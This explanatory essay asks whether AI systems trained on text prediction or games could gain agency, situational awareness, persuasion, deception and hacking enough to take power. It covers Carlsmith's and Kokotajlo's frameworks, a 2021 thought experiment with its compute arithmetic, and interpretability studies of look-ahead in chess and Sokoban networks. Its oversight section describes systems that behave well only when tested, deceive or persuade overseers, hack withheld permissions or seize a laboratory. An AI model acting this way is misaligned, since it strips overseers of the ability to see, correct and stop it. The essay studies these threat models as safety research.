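# Could AI systems trained to predict text or play games gain the skills to take power?

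## The question, the two kinds of training and the skills at issue

Two kinds of training produce most of today's leading AI systems. In one, a neural network learns to predict text. In the other, it learns from reward, as game-playing programs do. Although predicting text and winning games are far removed from taking power, a network can learn skills that its training objective doesn't specify if they help it score well. The question is whether those skills include agency, knowledge of its own situation, persuasion and computer hacking, and whether these four together would let an AI system gain power and escape human oversight. Human oversight here means people's ability to see what the system does, correct it and stop it.

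The framing of the question here comes from two philosophers. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, defined the kind of AI system that would make the worry about AI taking power serious. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, later proposed four questions for working out whether a given training process would produce such a system.

### Predicting the next token

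Language models work on tokens, short pieces of text that are often whole words. Next-token prediction trains a network to assign high probability to the next piece of text, given the text before it. Nobody has to label the data. As the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, each token in the training text serves as the right answer for the tokens that precede it. The network's error on a text of $T$ tokens, its loss, is

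$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability that the network gave it. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the same objective with the sign reversed, as a sum of log probabilities to push up, averaged over the whole body of training text.

Take the sentence "The thief picked the lock", count each word as one token, and suppose that a network gives these probabilities (the numbers are invented, the logarithms natural):

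| Next token | Probability, given the words before it | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| thief | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| picked | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| the | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| lock | 0.4 | 0.92 |

The loss on the sentence is 15.43. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss slightly, and repeats this many times with more text.

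From this sentence alone, 0.4 may be a fair guess for the last word, "lock", since thieves also pick pockets. But if the previous page described a dark house and a bolted door, a network that has kept track of the scene can give "lock" a probability of 0.8, which lowers its loss by 0.69. Learning any fact about people, institutions or software that makes some text easier to predict lowers the loss in the same way, so this simple objective can teach a network a lot. It does not directly give the network practice in acting, because the network's predictions don't change the text.

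### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they led to reward. The rule by which a network chooses its actions is its policy, written $\pi_\theta$, with $\theta$ standing for the parameters. Training looks for parameters that make the expected reward as high as possible. For a language model, *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) writes this as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x, y)]$$

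Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, $y$ is the model's whole response, and $R$ is a reward between 0 and 1 that is given only once the response is complete.

Suppose, for example, that the reward is 1 for winning a game and 0 for anything else, and that in a certain position the network can attack or defend. Attacking leads to a win six times in ten, and defending twice in ten. A policy that attacks half the time has an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. If it attacks nine times in ten, the expected reward is 0.56. Training shifts probability towards the moves the network made in games it won, so nobody has to tell it that attacking is better. This is a crude way to assign credit, because it also makes the blunders in a won game more likely, and such errors take a great many games to average out.

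Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a system plays against copies of itself, so no human has to supply examples. The opponent improves as fast as the learner, so the win rate can stay near one half while both get better. A trick that beats the current copy earns reward until the copies learn to counter it. In a game with hidden information, such as poker, this process keeps rewarding better bluffing and better detection of bluffs.

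*Agentic Large Language Models* calls reinforcement learning inherently circular, because the network learns from the results of its own actions. Reinforcement learning therefore directly rewards looking several moves ahead, while text prediction rewards it only indirectly. But training on a game is narrower, since learning chess gives a system no reason to know that computers, companies or people exist outside the board. A text predictor reads about all of them.

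### How current systems combine the two

Developers now use both kinds of training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes the usual order. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge of the world but does not reliably do what a user asks. The later stages, called post-training, shape the model's behaviour. The model first learns to imitate curated pairs of instructions and responses, and then, in many cases, goes through reinforcement learning.

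*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a technical report on one of NVIDIA's language models, describes a recent example of that last stage. The model practises using a computer terminal, software engineering, office work, web search, calling software tools, mathematics and much else, all in one training run. The method uses verifiable rewards, meaning that a check on the result, such as whether a repaired program passes its tests, can determine the score. The model makes sixteen attempts at each sample task, and training favours the attempts that score better than the rest of their group. An attempt can run to 48,000 tokens early in training and 64,000 later. NVIDIA's engineers also varied the software through which the model reaches its tools, so that it would not depend on one set-up.

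Reinforcement learning in effect makes the model a game player, with the tasks as its games. A base model outputs each token as an estimate of what a writer would have put next. During reinforcement learning, the same network's tokens form actions, such as a command that deletes a file, and each action is scored by its results. A system that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal in this way, usually with software tools, is called an agent. So if a 2026 model turns out to be good at hacking, "it only predicts text" no longer accurately explains where the skill came from, and one has to ask how much of it was there after pretraining and how much the later practice added.

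### Carlsmith's three properties

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) was concerned about what he called APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done very well. These tasks include scientific research, engineering, military and political strategy, hacking and persuasion. The system need not match people at everything, and it can consist of many smaller systems working together. Carlsmith deliberately set this bar low and accepted that some systems above it might pose little threat.

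Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The standard case is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. Carlsmith counted any system close enough to this that people could predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner, whatever algorithm it used. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, qualifies, but a thermostat does not. Carlsmith was unsure about AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft, because it carried out long, flexible strategies but perhaps without representing their consequences. If someone gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text predictor, the opening words of an excellent business plan, the plan it wrote would not count as agentic planning unless the model was choosing its words to promote some objective.

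A system has strategic awareness if its model of the world is good enough to foresee the effects of gaining and keeping power. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could say, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The system must also use that knowledge in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board.

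The worry is much weaker if any one of the three is missing. A system without advanced capability could try to gain power and fail. One that doesn't plan would not pursue power as a means to something else, and one that plans without strategic awareness cannot recognize that power would help. Carlsmith built a wider argument about catastrophe on this definition, adding premises about incentives and objectives.

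The same work also considers how such properties might arise unintentionally. Training a network to predict text could, with enough sophistication, produce internal computation that makes and executes plans, and the designers might be unable to tell. Training on large amounts of internet text also seems unlikely to keep a system ignorant of its strategic position. But for Carlsmith, the main reason to expect planning systems is that they are useful and people will want to build them. People have often argued that an AI system will need the same abilities humans use for a task. Carlsmith's impression is that such arguments have a poor record, a warning that applies to much of the reasoning in this field.

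Carlsmith returned to the definition in a 2025 essay in the series "How do we solve the alignment problem?" and split agentic planning more finely. He distinguished the ability to plan from having a plan drive one's behaviour in a given case; language models might be able to plan without their plans driving what they do. The system must also stay coherent enough to finish what it planned, so a model that writes a sensible forty-step plan but drops it at step six lacks the ability in practice.

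### Kokotajlo's four questions

Carlsmith's definition gives the thing to look for, but no way of telling in advance whether a particular training process will yield it. That gap came up in a forum exchange about OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7), two imagined systems from 2021 that Kokotajlo had described in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. Kokotajlo thought both would be APS systems. The other party to the exchange did not exactly disagree, but could not see the mechanism: how agent-like would such a system be, and through what actions could it take over anything? Kokotajlo had not worked out a full answer and instead suggested how people might reason towards one. In substance, the four questions are:

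1. Which skills or properties would combine into an APS system? Kokotajlo listed agency, reasoning and situational awareness, and then, with a "maybe", persuasion, deception and hacking.
2. Does the training process reward those skills? That is, does a network that develops them do better in training, so that training reinforces them?
3. Is the model big enough that it could, in principle, come to have them?
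4. Does training last long enough that it probably will have them in practice?

Most of the argument is about question two. Training can produce a skill that nobody wanted, as long as the skill raises the score on something else. A Go program, for example, would not learn to hack however large it was or however long it trained on Go, because knowing how software fails does not help it win. That knowledge does help a text predictor, since a network that follows the logic of security manuals and reports of break-ins can predict them better. It helps an agent that earns reward for fixing programs even more. AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, applies the same reasoning to an imagined coding agent, which becomes a good hacker through the same training environments that teach it to write code and browse the web.

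A network's size and the length of its training matter separately because a network can be large enough to hold a skill and still never learn it. The skill may help with only one sentence in a million, or be rewarded so rarely that training ends first. Size and training length both require computation, which is why Kokotajlo's thought experiment starts with a given amount of it.

The questions are easier to use for explaining the skills of a finished model than for predicting those of a future one. If a finished model has a skill, it was evidently big enough and trained for long enough, so the remaining task is to find which part of the training produced the skill. If the skill is missing, the training may have rewarded it too little, the network may have been too small, the run may have been too short, or the test may have failed to bring the skill out. Telling these explanations apart takes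 an experiment that changes one factor at a time.

The exchange also mentions "powerbase ability", which here means the ability to take control of a leading AI laboratory. Kokotajlo thought both imagined systems would probably have it. Unlike the skills in the list, this ability depends on the system's surroundings as well as on the system itself. A model that could take control of a careless laboratory might fail against a careful one.

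### What the skills could do to oversight

Each skill could weaken human oversight. Agency lets a system carry a task through hundreds of steps before a person looks at any of them. Reasoning could help it find ways to reach a result that overseers did not foresee and so did not guard against. Situational awareness is a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. It includes evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, which could let a system behave well only while being tested. A system skilled at persuasion could convince the people with the authority to stop it that they should not. Deception would give overseers a false picture of what the system has done or can do. Hacking could give the system access to computers and permissions that overseers had withheld, or let it tamper with the records they rely on.

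Some of this is no longer conjecture. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on the work of more than 100 experts. According to AI Governance Tracker, a website that summarises the report, autonomous agents make it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which raises the risk that dangerous abilities go undetected before release.

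### Capability and motive

Whether an AI system could take power is a separate question from whether it would try. Carlsmith's 2025 essay illustrates this with an employee who considers stealing about $10 million from her company by hacking into its payment system, and who gives herself a 50% chance of success. Her decision depends not only on her ability to get in but also on how much she likes her job, how much she wants money that she would have to spend on the run, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how badly she wants to avoid getting caught. A happier colleague with the same skills might never consider it. The absence of a theft therefore doesn't show that the company's staff lack the skill, and if the company hired her to test the payment system, her breaking in wouldn't show whether she is honest. Capability still affects motivation, since better odds of success make the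 theft more tempting.

A person often gives an AI system its goal. If a model breaks into a practice network because a researcher told it to, it has still shown that it can, which is enough for a question about capability. People disagree about whether AI systems with many different goals would come to seek power unprompted. Carlsmith thinks power is useful for a wide range of objectives, while Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the mathematical results that others have offered to support that idea.

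## OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7), two imagined systems from 2021

Kokotajlo's four questions grew out of a thought experiment in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, posted in March 2021. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. In the thought experiment, computers become a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match, while AI methods develop as they really did up to 2020. Training computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers. AlphaStar and GPT-3 each took roughly $10^{23}$ FLOP to train. Kokotajlo considers what their makers would have built with a trillion times more, or $10^{35}$ FLOP.

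Kokotajlo asked this because of a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave roughly even odds that $10^{35}$ FLOP would be enough to train "transformative" AI with the methods of the time. Such AI would set off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Kokotajlo put the chance at 90%, and would have said 99% if he hadn't allowed for overconfidence and other people's views. His figure covers five designs together. Three simulate evolution, engineering tests or brains, and the other two, OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7), extend game playing and text prediction.

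### OmegaStar

AlphaStar had about $10^8$ parameters, a tenth of the number of synapses in a honeybee's brain. OmegaStar would have ten million times as many, which Kokotajlo took to be the size of a human brain. Such a network would need at most $10^{30}$ FLOP to match AlphaStar at StarCraft. It would then play the other games on Steam, an online shop that sells about 30,000, spending as long on each as AlphaStar had spent on StarCraft. It would keep switching between games so that learning one did not erase another. Kokotajlo estimated that this would take $10^{34}$ FLOP, a tenth of the compute budget. At $10^{30}$ FLOP per game, the total is actually $3 \times 10^{34}$, which is still well within the budget.

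OmegaStar would use some of the remaining computation to predict the next word in text from across the entire internet, along with hidden words, missing pieces of images and later parts of videos. Finally, it would chat with billions of people and earn reward for keeping them engaged. Kokotajlo had no further ideas for using the computation.

OmegaStar's makers add text prediction and contact with humans to its game playing, and these are the two things that could teach it about the world outside its games.

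### Amp(GPT-7)

The second system begins with GPT-7, an imagined successor to GPT-3 with $10^{17}$ parameters, trained on $10^{17}$ pieces of text, audio and video. Training a network of this kind takes about six FLOP per parameter for each piece of data, so training GPT-7 would use about $6 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP, over half the budget. If the trend in earlier models continued, its loss would be about a quarter of GPT-3's.

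"Amp" stands for amplification. People would write a large library of functions. Some would get GPT-7 to do one small job, such as splitting a vague question into concrete ones, drafting a plan or scoring a text for accuracy. Others would search the web, click on a page or train a new version of GPT-7 on chosen data. Larger functions would call smaller ones. A fact-checker, for instance, would divide an article into paragraphs, extract the factual claims, write a search query for each and compare the results with the claim. An article-writing function could call the fact-checker.

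Kokotajlo called the arrangement a "chinese-room bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's story of a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. In its most developed form, the bureaucracy repeatedly takes in new information, condenses it into notes for later calls and data for further training, makes plans and carries them out. A text file of its goals is passed from call to call. The bureaucracy as a whole is an agent, even though each call to GPT-7 only makes a prediction.

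### The arithmetic of the selection step

The last step improves the bureaucracies by selection. Kokotajlo would connect 50,000 of them to the internet, let each make 100 million calls to GPT-7, copy the ones that did best, and repeat this for 50,000 generations. If a call counts as one second of thought, each run lasts about three years. A footnote to *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* multiplies this out, at $6 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per call:

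$$6 \times 10^{17} \times 10^{8} \times 50{,}000 \times 50{,}000 = 1.5 \times 10^{35}$$

The multiplication is correct, but a reader found two errors in its inputs, and Kokotajlo thanked the reader for the correction. First, the calculation used six FLOP per parameter for each token, which is what training takes. Running a finished network needs only two, which cuts the total to $5 \times 10^{34}$. Adding the training of GPT-7 brings it to $1.1 \times 10^{35}$ FLOP, almost exactly the budget.

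The second fault is much larger, and correcting it makes the scheme look less feasible. The footnote counts each call as a single token, but a call that drafts a plan or reads a web page can easily use a thousand. At a thousand tokens per call, selection would take $5 \times 10^{37}$ FLOP, 500 times the whole budget. Spending all $10^{35}$ FLOP on selection would then allow 100 generations instead of 50,000. Nobody knows whether either number would be enough.

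### The four questions applied to each system

Kokotajlo described how the two systems would be trained and left readers to infer what they could do. The second of the four questions, whether training rewards a skill, can be put to each skill on Kokotajlo's list:

| Skill | OmegaStar | Amp(GPT-7) |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Rewarded by long games | Built into the bureaucracy, then rewarded by selection |
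| Reasoning | Rewarded by games and text prediction | Rewarded by text prediction and selection |
| Situational awareness | Not rewarded by most games; partly by text and chat | Partly rewarded by text; further training teaches it how its own functions work |
| Persuasion | Rewarded by chat, if it keeps users engaged | Rewarded by selection, if success depends on people |
| Deception | Rewarded by games with bluffing, and by chat if lies keep users engaged | Rewarded by selection, if whoever scores the results can be fooled |
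| Hacking | Text prediction rewards knowledge of it, but nothing gives practice | Text prediction rewards knowledge of it; selection rewards practice only if break-ins raise the score |

Several of these entries are guesses. Long games reward planning, but it isn't clear that they had taught AlphaStar to plan. Kokotajlo conceded that AlphaStar seemed to rely on rules of thumb, because opponents could sometimes trick it into repeating the same stupid mistake, and added that insects have this weakness too. The hope that OmegaStar would do better rested on its size. But training on thirty thousand games might instead teach it a separate set of habits for each. Kokotajlo wrote only that "maybe" it would pick up skills that carry over from one game to another.

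Predicting articles about neural networks rewards a model for knowing how such networks work, but not for the situational awareness to recognize that it is one. OmegaStar might learn this from chatting with users, since they would ask it what it is. Amp could learn it more directly, because GPT-7 receives further training on the library of functions and each call can read the notes and goals left by earlier calls.

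The largest gap in the description of Amp is how performance would be scored. Kokotajlo wrote that the best-performing bureaucracies would be copied, but he didn't name the task, and most of what makes Amp sound dangerous depends on it. Selection might favour fraud and hacking if the task were to earn money online. If the task were to check facts, persuasion would hardly matter, and hacking would help mainly with tampering with the scoring.

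The third question, about size, is easier. Both networks are vastly larger than any that existed in 2021, so they probably have enough capacity for the skills. The comparison with a brain is loose because it counts one parameter as one synapse, and nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to a synapse.

Kokotajlo had some evidence on the fourth question, the length of training, but only for text prediction. The writer Gwern Branwen had extrapolated from GPT-3 that a brain-sized network would predict text as well as people do after about $10^{30}$ FLOP. Lukas Finnveden, who commented on a draft, found the method odd and thought $10^{27}$ might be enough on some tests if recent progress continued. Both figures are far below $10^{35}$, but nobody had a similar curve showing how much training it takes to become a good hacker or a persuasive liar.

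### Objections to the designs

A reviewer of *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* on the same forum liked its approach of fixing an amount of computation and asking what people could build with it, but objected that the examples "describe inputs, not outcomes." They gave enormous numbers for the inputs and left readers to imagine that something extraordinary would result.

Amp, for example, consists of two large projects, training a model and then running a selection scheme, and combining them saves no computation. The reviewer also asked why nobody had tried the second project with GPT-3. A small version might use about 1,600 bureaucracies for 1,600 generations, with 10,000 calls per run. At 35 tokens per call and two FLOP per parameter for each token, that would take about as much computation as training GPT-3 did. If 1,600 generations are too few, the reviewer asked what they would be too few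 to achieve.

The point about outcomes is fair and also applies to the entries in the table. The experiment with GPT-3 would have been informative had it worked, but a failure would have shown little about Amp, because errors accumulate over a long task. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and one bad step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its jobs. At 90%, it finishes about one in 38,000, so probably none of 1,600 bureaucracies would succeed, leaving nothing for selection to copy. A better predictor could therefore make the previously hopeless second project work. But Kokotajlo lacked a reason to think that GPT-7 would be reliable enough for runs of 100 million calls.

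Kokotajlo agreed in reply that the case for the designs could have been much fuller. Kokotajlo could have cited scaling laws, the regular way loss had fallen as models grew, and argued that a method good enough for StarCraft should work for other games and that Amp combines the strengths of neural networks with those of ordinary software. Kokotajlo left this out partly for lack of time and space, and partly out of unease about publishing designs for powerful AI. That unease was also why the thought experiment used twelve orders of magnitude when six would have made much the same point. Kokotajlo had hoped readers would name a specific design and explain why it would fail.

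After talking to people who doubted scaling, Kokotajlo explained in the comments on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* how even $10^{35}$ FLOP might fall short. The scaling trend might level off, as it arguably had for an older type of language network. Kokotajlo gave this a 20% chance of happening within the next six orders of magnitude, in which case Amp would probably fail and perhaps OmegaStar too. Skills whose benefits appear only after months might also need training tasks that last for months, in which case a trillion times more computation would produce impressive chatbots and little else. Data might also run out. These doubts lowered Kokotajlo's estimate that $10^{35}$ FLOP would be enough from 90% to 80%. Carlsmith's estimate was 65%, with 25% for an increase of only six orders of magnitude.

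Some people told Kokotajlo that when a very large network is trained by reinforcement learning, the signal used to adjust its parameters might fade as it passes through the network, which could make OmegaStar worse than a smaller version. The scaling evidence came mostly from text predictors, so it supported GPT-7 more than OmegaStar.

### How would OmegaStar take over anything?

Kokotajlo's questioner did not see how OmegaStar could take control of an AI laboratory, and these numbers don't show how. Kokotajlo's short answer described what both systems could achieve, but not how they would do it. He said they could deceive people into thinking they were trustworthy or harmless, and that they and their variants could do a good deal of the economy's work once companies used them widely.

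OmegaStar, as Kokotajlo described it, would have difficulty taking power because it can only operate game controls and send chat messages. To reach a laboratory's computers, it would have to persuade someone it chats with to run a program or hand over a password. Amp can write code, use the internet and train new versions of itself, so it is much easier to imagine how it could take power. Kokotajlo mentioned that OmegaStar could take GPT-7's place inside the bureaucracy. That would remove the difficulty, but OmegaStar's access to the world would then come from Amp's design, not from anything it learned in games.

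### The two systems compared with AI in 2026

Training runs are still far below $10^{35}$ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks them, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a higher New York Times estimate of nearly $10^{27}$ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That estimate is about 3,000 times GPT-3's computation, or three and a half of Kokotajlo's twelve orders of magnitude.

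Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued from $10^{27}$ in 2026, developers would reach $10^{29}$ around 2029 and $10^{35}$ around 2038. Kokotajlo suggested debating the $10^{29}$ level with anyone who found $10^{35}$ too easy. Both dates assume that developers can get enough money, chips and electricity to sustain the growth.

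The amount of computation used to train a model has become a poorer guide to its ability, though, because methods have improved, while the thought experiment holds them fixed. OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some people suspect that xAI lacked other companies' improvements in method. So a 2026 model can have skills that Kokotajlo expected only from a far larger one, but this doesn't show that scale alone would have produced them.

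Today's agents closely resemble Amp in design. They search the web, write and run code, make plans, keep notes for later steps and hand parts of a job to other copies of the model. Standing instructions from the developer serve the same purpose as Amp's mission statement. There could also soon be far more of these agents than Kokotajlo's 50,000 bureaucracies. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion if they run on cheap models.

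Amp differs from the models of 2026 mainly in how it improves. Its selection process copies whole bureaucracies that succeed at a task over runs of 100 million calls. Kokotajlo left the task open, so we can only guess what the process would reward. Developers in 2026 use reinforcement learning to adjust the model's own parameters, on tasks with a stated score and mostly over much shorter attempts. For a model such as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, anyone can look up what training rewarded.

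## Chess and Sokoban networks that learned to look ahead

AlphaStar kept repeating the same mistake, which made Kokotajlo think that it relied on rules of thumb. But watching a system play can't show whether it plans, because a good rule of thumb and a good plan often lead to the same move. Researchers have since looked inside smaller game-playing networks. In two of them, one that plays chess and one that solves the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, they found something that works like a plan, although nobody had programmed the networks to make one.

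### Search around a network and look-ahead inside it

The best-known game programs plan ahead using search procedures that people wrote. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, combines a neural network with a search program. Given a position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. The search program tries those moves on a simulated board, runs the network again on each new position, and follows the better lines further. It then plays the move it has explored most. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that AlphaZero needed a perfect simulator of the rules. Its successor, MuZero, learned its own model of the game and searched with that, but its designers still supplied the search procedure. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls the combination of search and learned evaluation essential to success in two-player games.

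Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is the strongest neural chess engine and has the same two parts. With the search program switched off, the network has to choose a move in a single pass through its layers, but it still reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It might do this by using an enormous number of rules of thumb, such as preferring knight moves that attack two pieces at once, or it might look ahead within that single pass.

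The second possibility is less surprising because Leela's developers trained this version of the network to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version. The network saw only each position and the search's result, but those results came from looking ahead. The Sokoban network had no search results to imitate.

### How researchers found look-ahead in Leela

Leela handles the 64 squares much as a language model handles 64 tokens. At each of its 15 layers, it has a separate set of numbers, called activations, for every square, so researchers can test what the network has stored in a particular square's activations.

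Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, started with 900,000 chess puzzles. They removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough for them, and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of these, White can win only by moving a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it. A white rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. The knight move loses a piece unless the rook move follows, so if Leela finds it by looking ahead, the network should hold important information on h4 before any piece has moved there.

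Activation patching tests this by replacing part of a network's internal activity to see whether it causes the output. The researchers ran Leela on the real position, then on an altered one with a single piece added, removed or moved, and saved the activations from the altered run. They then ran the real position again, but at one layer they overwrote one square's activations with the saved ones before letting the computation continue. If the probability of the correct move falls sharply, that square held information the network needed at that layer. With an obvious alteration, the test would also pick up rules of thumb, so the researchers chose changes that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but little effect on the weaker version's.

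In the early layers, overwriting the altered square had the largest effect. In the middle layers, the square where the player would move after the immediate move and the opponent's reply, h4 in the example, became unusually important. Overwriting it at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The log odds of a move with probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Among the 61 other squares, the largest drop was only 0.55, which would turn 50% into about 37%. In the last layers, the landing square of the immediate move, g6, mattered most.

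The network's attention heads, which move information between squares, provide a second line of evidence. One head often carries information from the later landing square back to the earlier one, from h4 to g6 in the example. Setting the single number that controls this link to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 such numbers to zero all at once had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When the researchers stopped these heads from carrying information about what the piece could do after its later move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

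The third line of evidence comes from a probe, a simple classifier that tests whether certain information can be read from a network's internal activity. Researchers train it on activations from many positions for which they know the answer, then test it on new ones. Given the landing square of the first move, the probe predicted the landing square of the player's next move with 92% accuracy. To check whether the probe was computing the answer itself instead of reading it from Leela's activations, Jenner and colleagues also trained probes on a copy of Leela with random parameters, and these reached only 15% accuracy.

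Probing and patching point to the same squares, which is stronger evidence than either would provide alone. A probe can detect information that the network never uses, and patching shows that the network uses something on a square but not what it is.

The result is still limited. The puzzles were unusually hard and Leela had solved all of them, so the result doesn't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues could not describe the procedure the network follows. They also tested only a single line of play, whereas a search program compares several and chooses the best.

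### One line of play or several?

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, addressed that last gap. Cruz first extended the tests to the player's third and fourth moves, which are the fifth and seventh counting both sides' turns. The fourth move was near the limit, where a probe did poorly but still better than on a random network. Cruz then collected 609 positions in which Leela gave two moves a probability of about one half each. Disturbing the square where one line's *later* move would land often made Leela favour the other line.

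This is good evidence that the network looks ahead along both lines. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the move probabilities must add up to one, so anything that lowers the probability of one move raises that of the other. The look-ahead also depended heavily on the type of position. Some attention heads responded mainly when checkmate was near, and the effects were strongest when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to. Cruz accepts that sophisticated pattern matching could explain the results.

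A newer Leela network seems to compute its candidate moves mostly separately and in parallel, comparing them mainly at the output. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's activity into small interpretable components and listed the 100 that most influenced each of the top two moves. The two lists overlapped by only 7% on average, and by under 2% when the network strongly preferred one move.

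Leela can also find the right move by looking ahead and then not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it skipped its remaining layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. The tests for look-ahead gave much the same results on these puzzles as on those Leela solved. But most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela's late layers favour safe moves. When the researchers shifted the activations at a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

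That is a case of Carlsmith's distinction between being able to plan and having the plan drive behaviour. It also means that a system can fail a test of an ability it has. Given enough time, Leela's search program recovers the moves that the network alone discards.

### Sokoban, learned from reward alone

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled room and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

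A Sokoban room could be four squares wide and four deep, with a box in the second column of the second row, the target in the bottom right corner, and a block of wall in the top right corner. The player stands just to the left of the box, ready to push it right. The box has to go two squares right and two squares down, and each push brings it one square closer to the target. But after two pushes to the right, the box is against the right-hand wall, directly below the block. To push it down, the player would have to stand where the block is, so the puzzle can no longer be solved. The player can solve it in eight moves by walking round to the top and pushing down twice, then walking round to the left and pushing right twice. Distance to the target doesn't reveal the trap, so the player has to work out where it will need to stand a few moves later.

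Researchers at DeepMind introduced a network that is very good at Sokoban in 2019. It is recurrent, meaning that it carries its internal activity over from one move to the next, and it repeats its computation three times before each move. It is trained by reinforcement learning on rooms with four boxes. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a version for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) that loses 0.1 points for each step, earns 1 for putting a box on a target, and earns 10 for finishing the puzzle. Nobody gives the network a search program, a simulator or examples of good play.

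In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for saying that such a network plans. It must form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by their predicted consequences, and act on them. Bush's team trained probes to read, for every square of the room, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. When these directions were drawn as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In the room described above, a correct plan would appear as two arrows pointing down, followed by two pointing right. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a similar probe could predict the movements of boxes 50 steps ahead with about 90% accuracy.

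The researchers then changed the networks' plans. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Left alone, the network took the short route. They edited its activity so that the probe would read "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the player took the long route in 90 to 99% of attempts and pushed the box along the long route in 56 to 81%. Random edits of similar size succeeded about 30% of the time for the player and 4 to 32% for the box. On harder, standard puzzles, Taufeeque and colleagues got the box to move in their chosen direction about half the time. Once they stopped editing, the network usually went back to a better plan.

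Extra computation before the first move also helped. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the network compute for six steps before moving, its success rate rose by 4.7%, and the gain was larger on puzzles with long solutions. On puzzles that it solved only after waiting, the network tended to push the first box too early when it didn't wait. During the wait, the plans that probes could read grew longer and more accurate. Bush and colleagues also found that readable plans and the benefit from waiting emerged together during training.

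The network had also learned to give itself this time. At the start of some puzzles, the player walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step lost points. Forcing the network to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of these early circles. When the researchers trained a version that could stand still for a smaller penalty, it did so in place of much of the walking. Training had evidently rewarded the delay, because a better plan gained more points than the delay lost.

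It was less clear at first whether the network compares plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it gave each plan a value, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined its parameters more closely in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, and found that it builds routes square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases it. If two routes for a box survive, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

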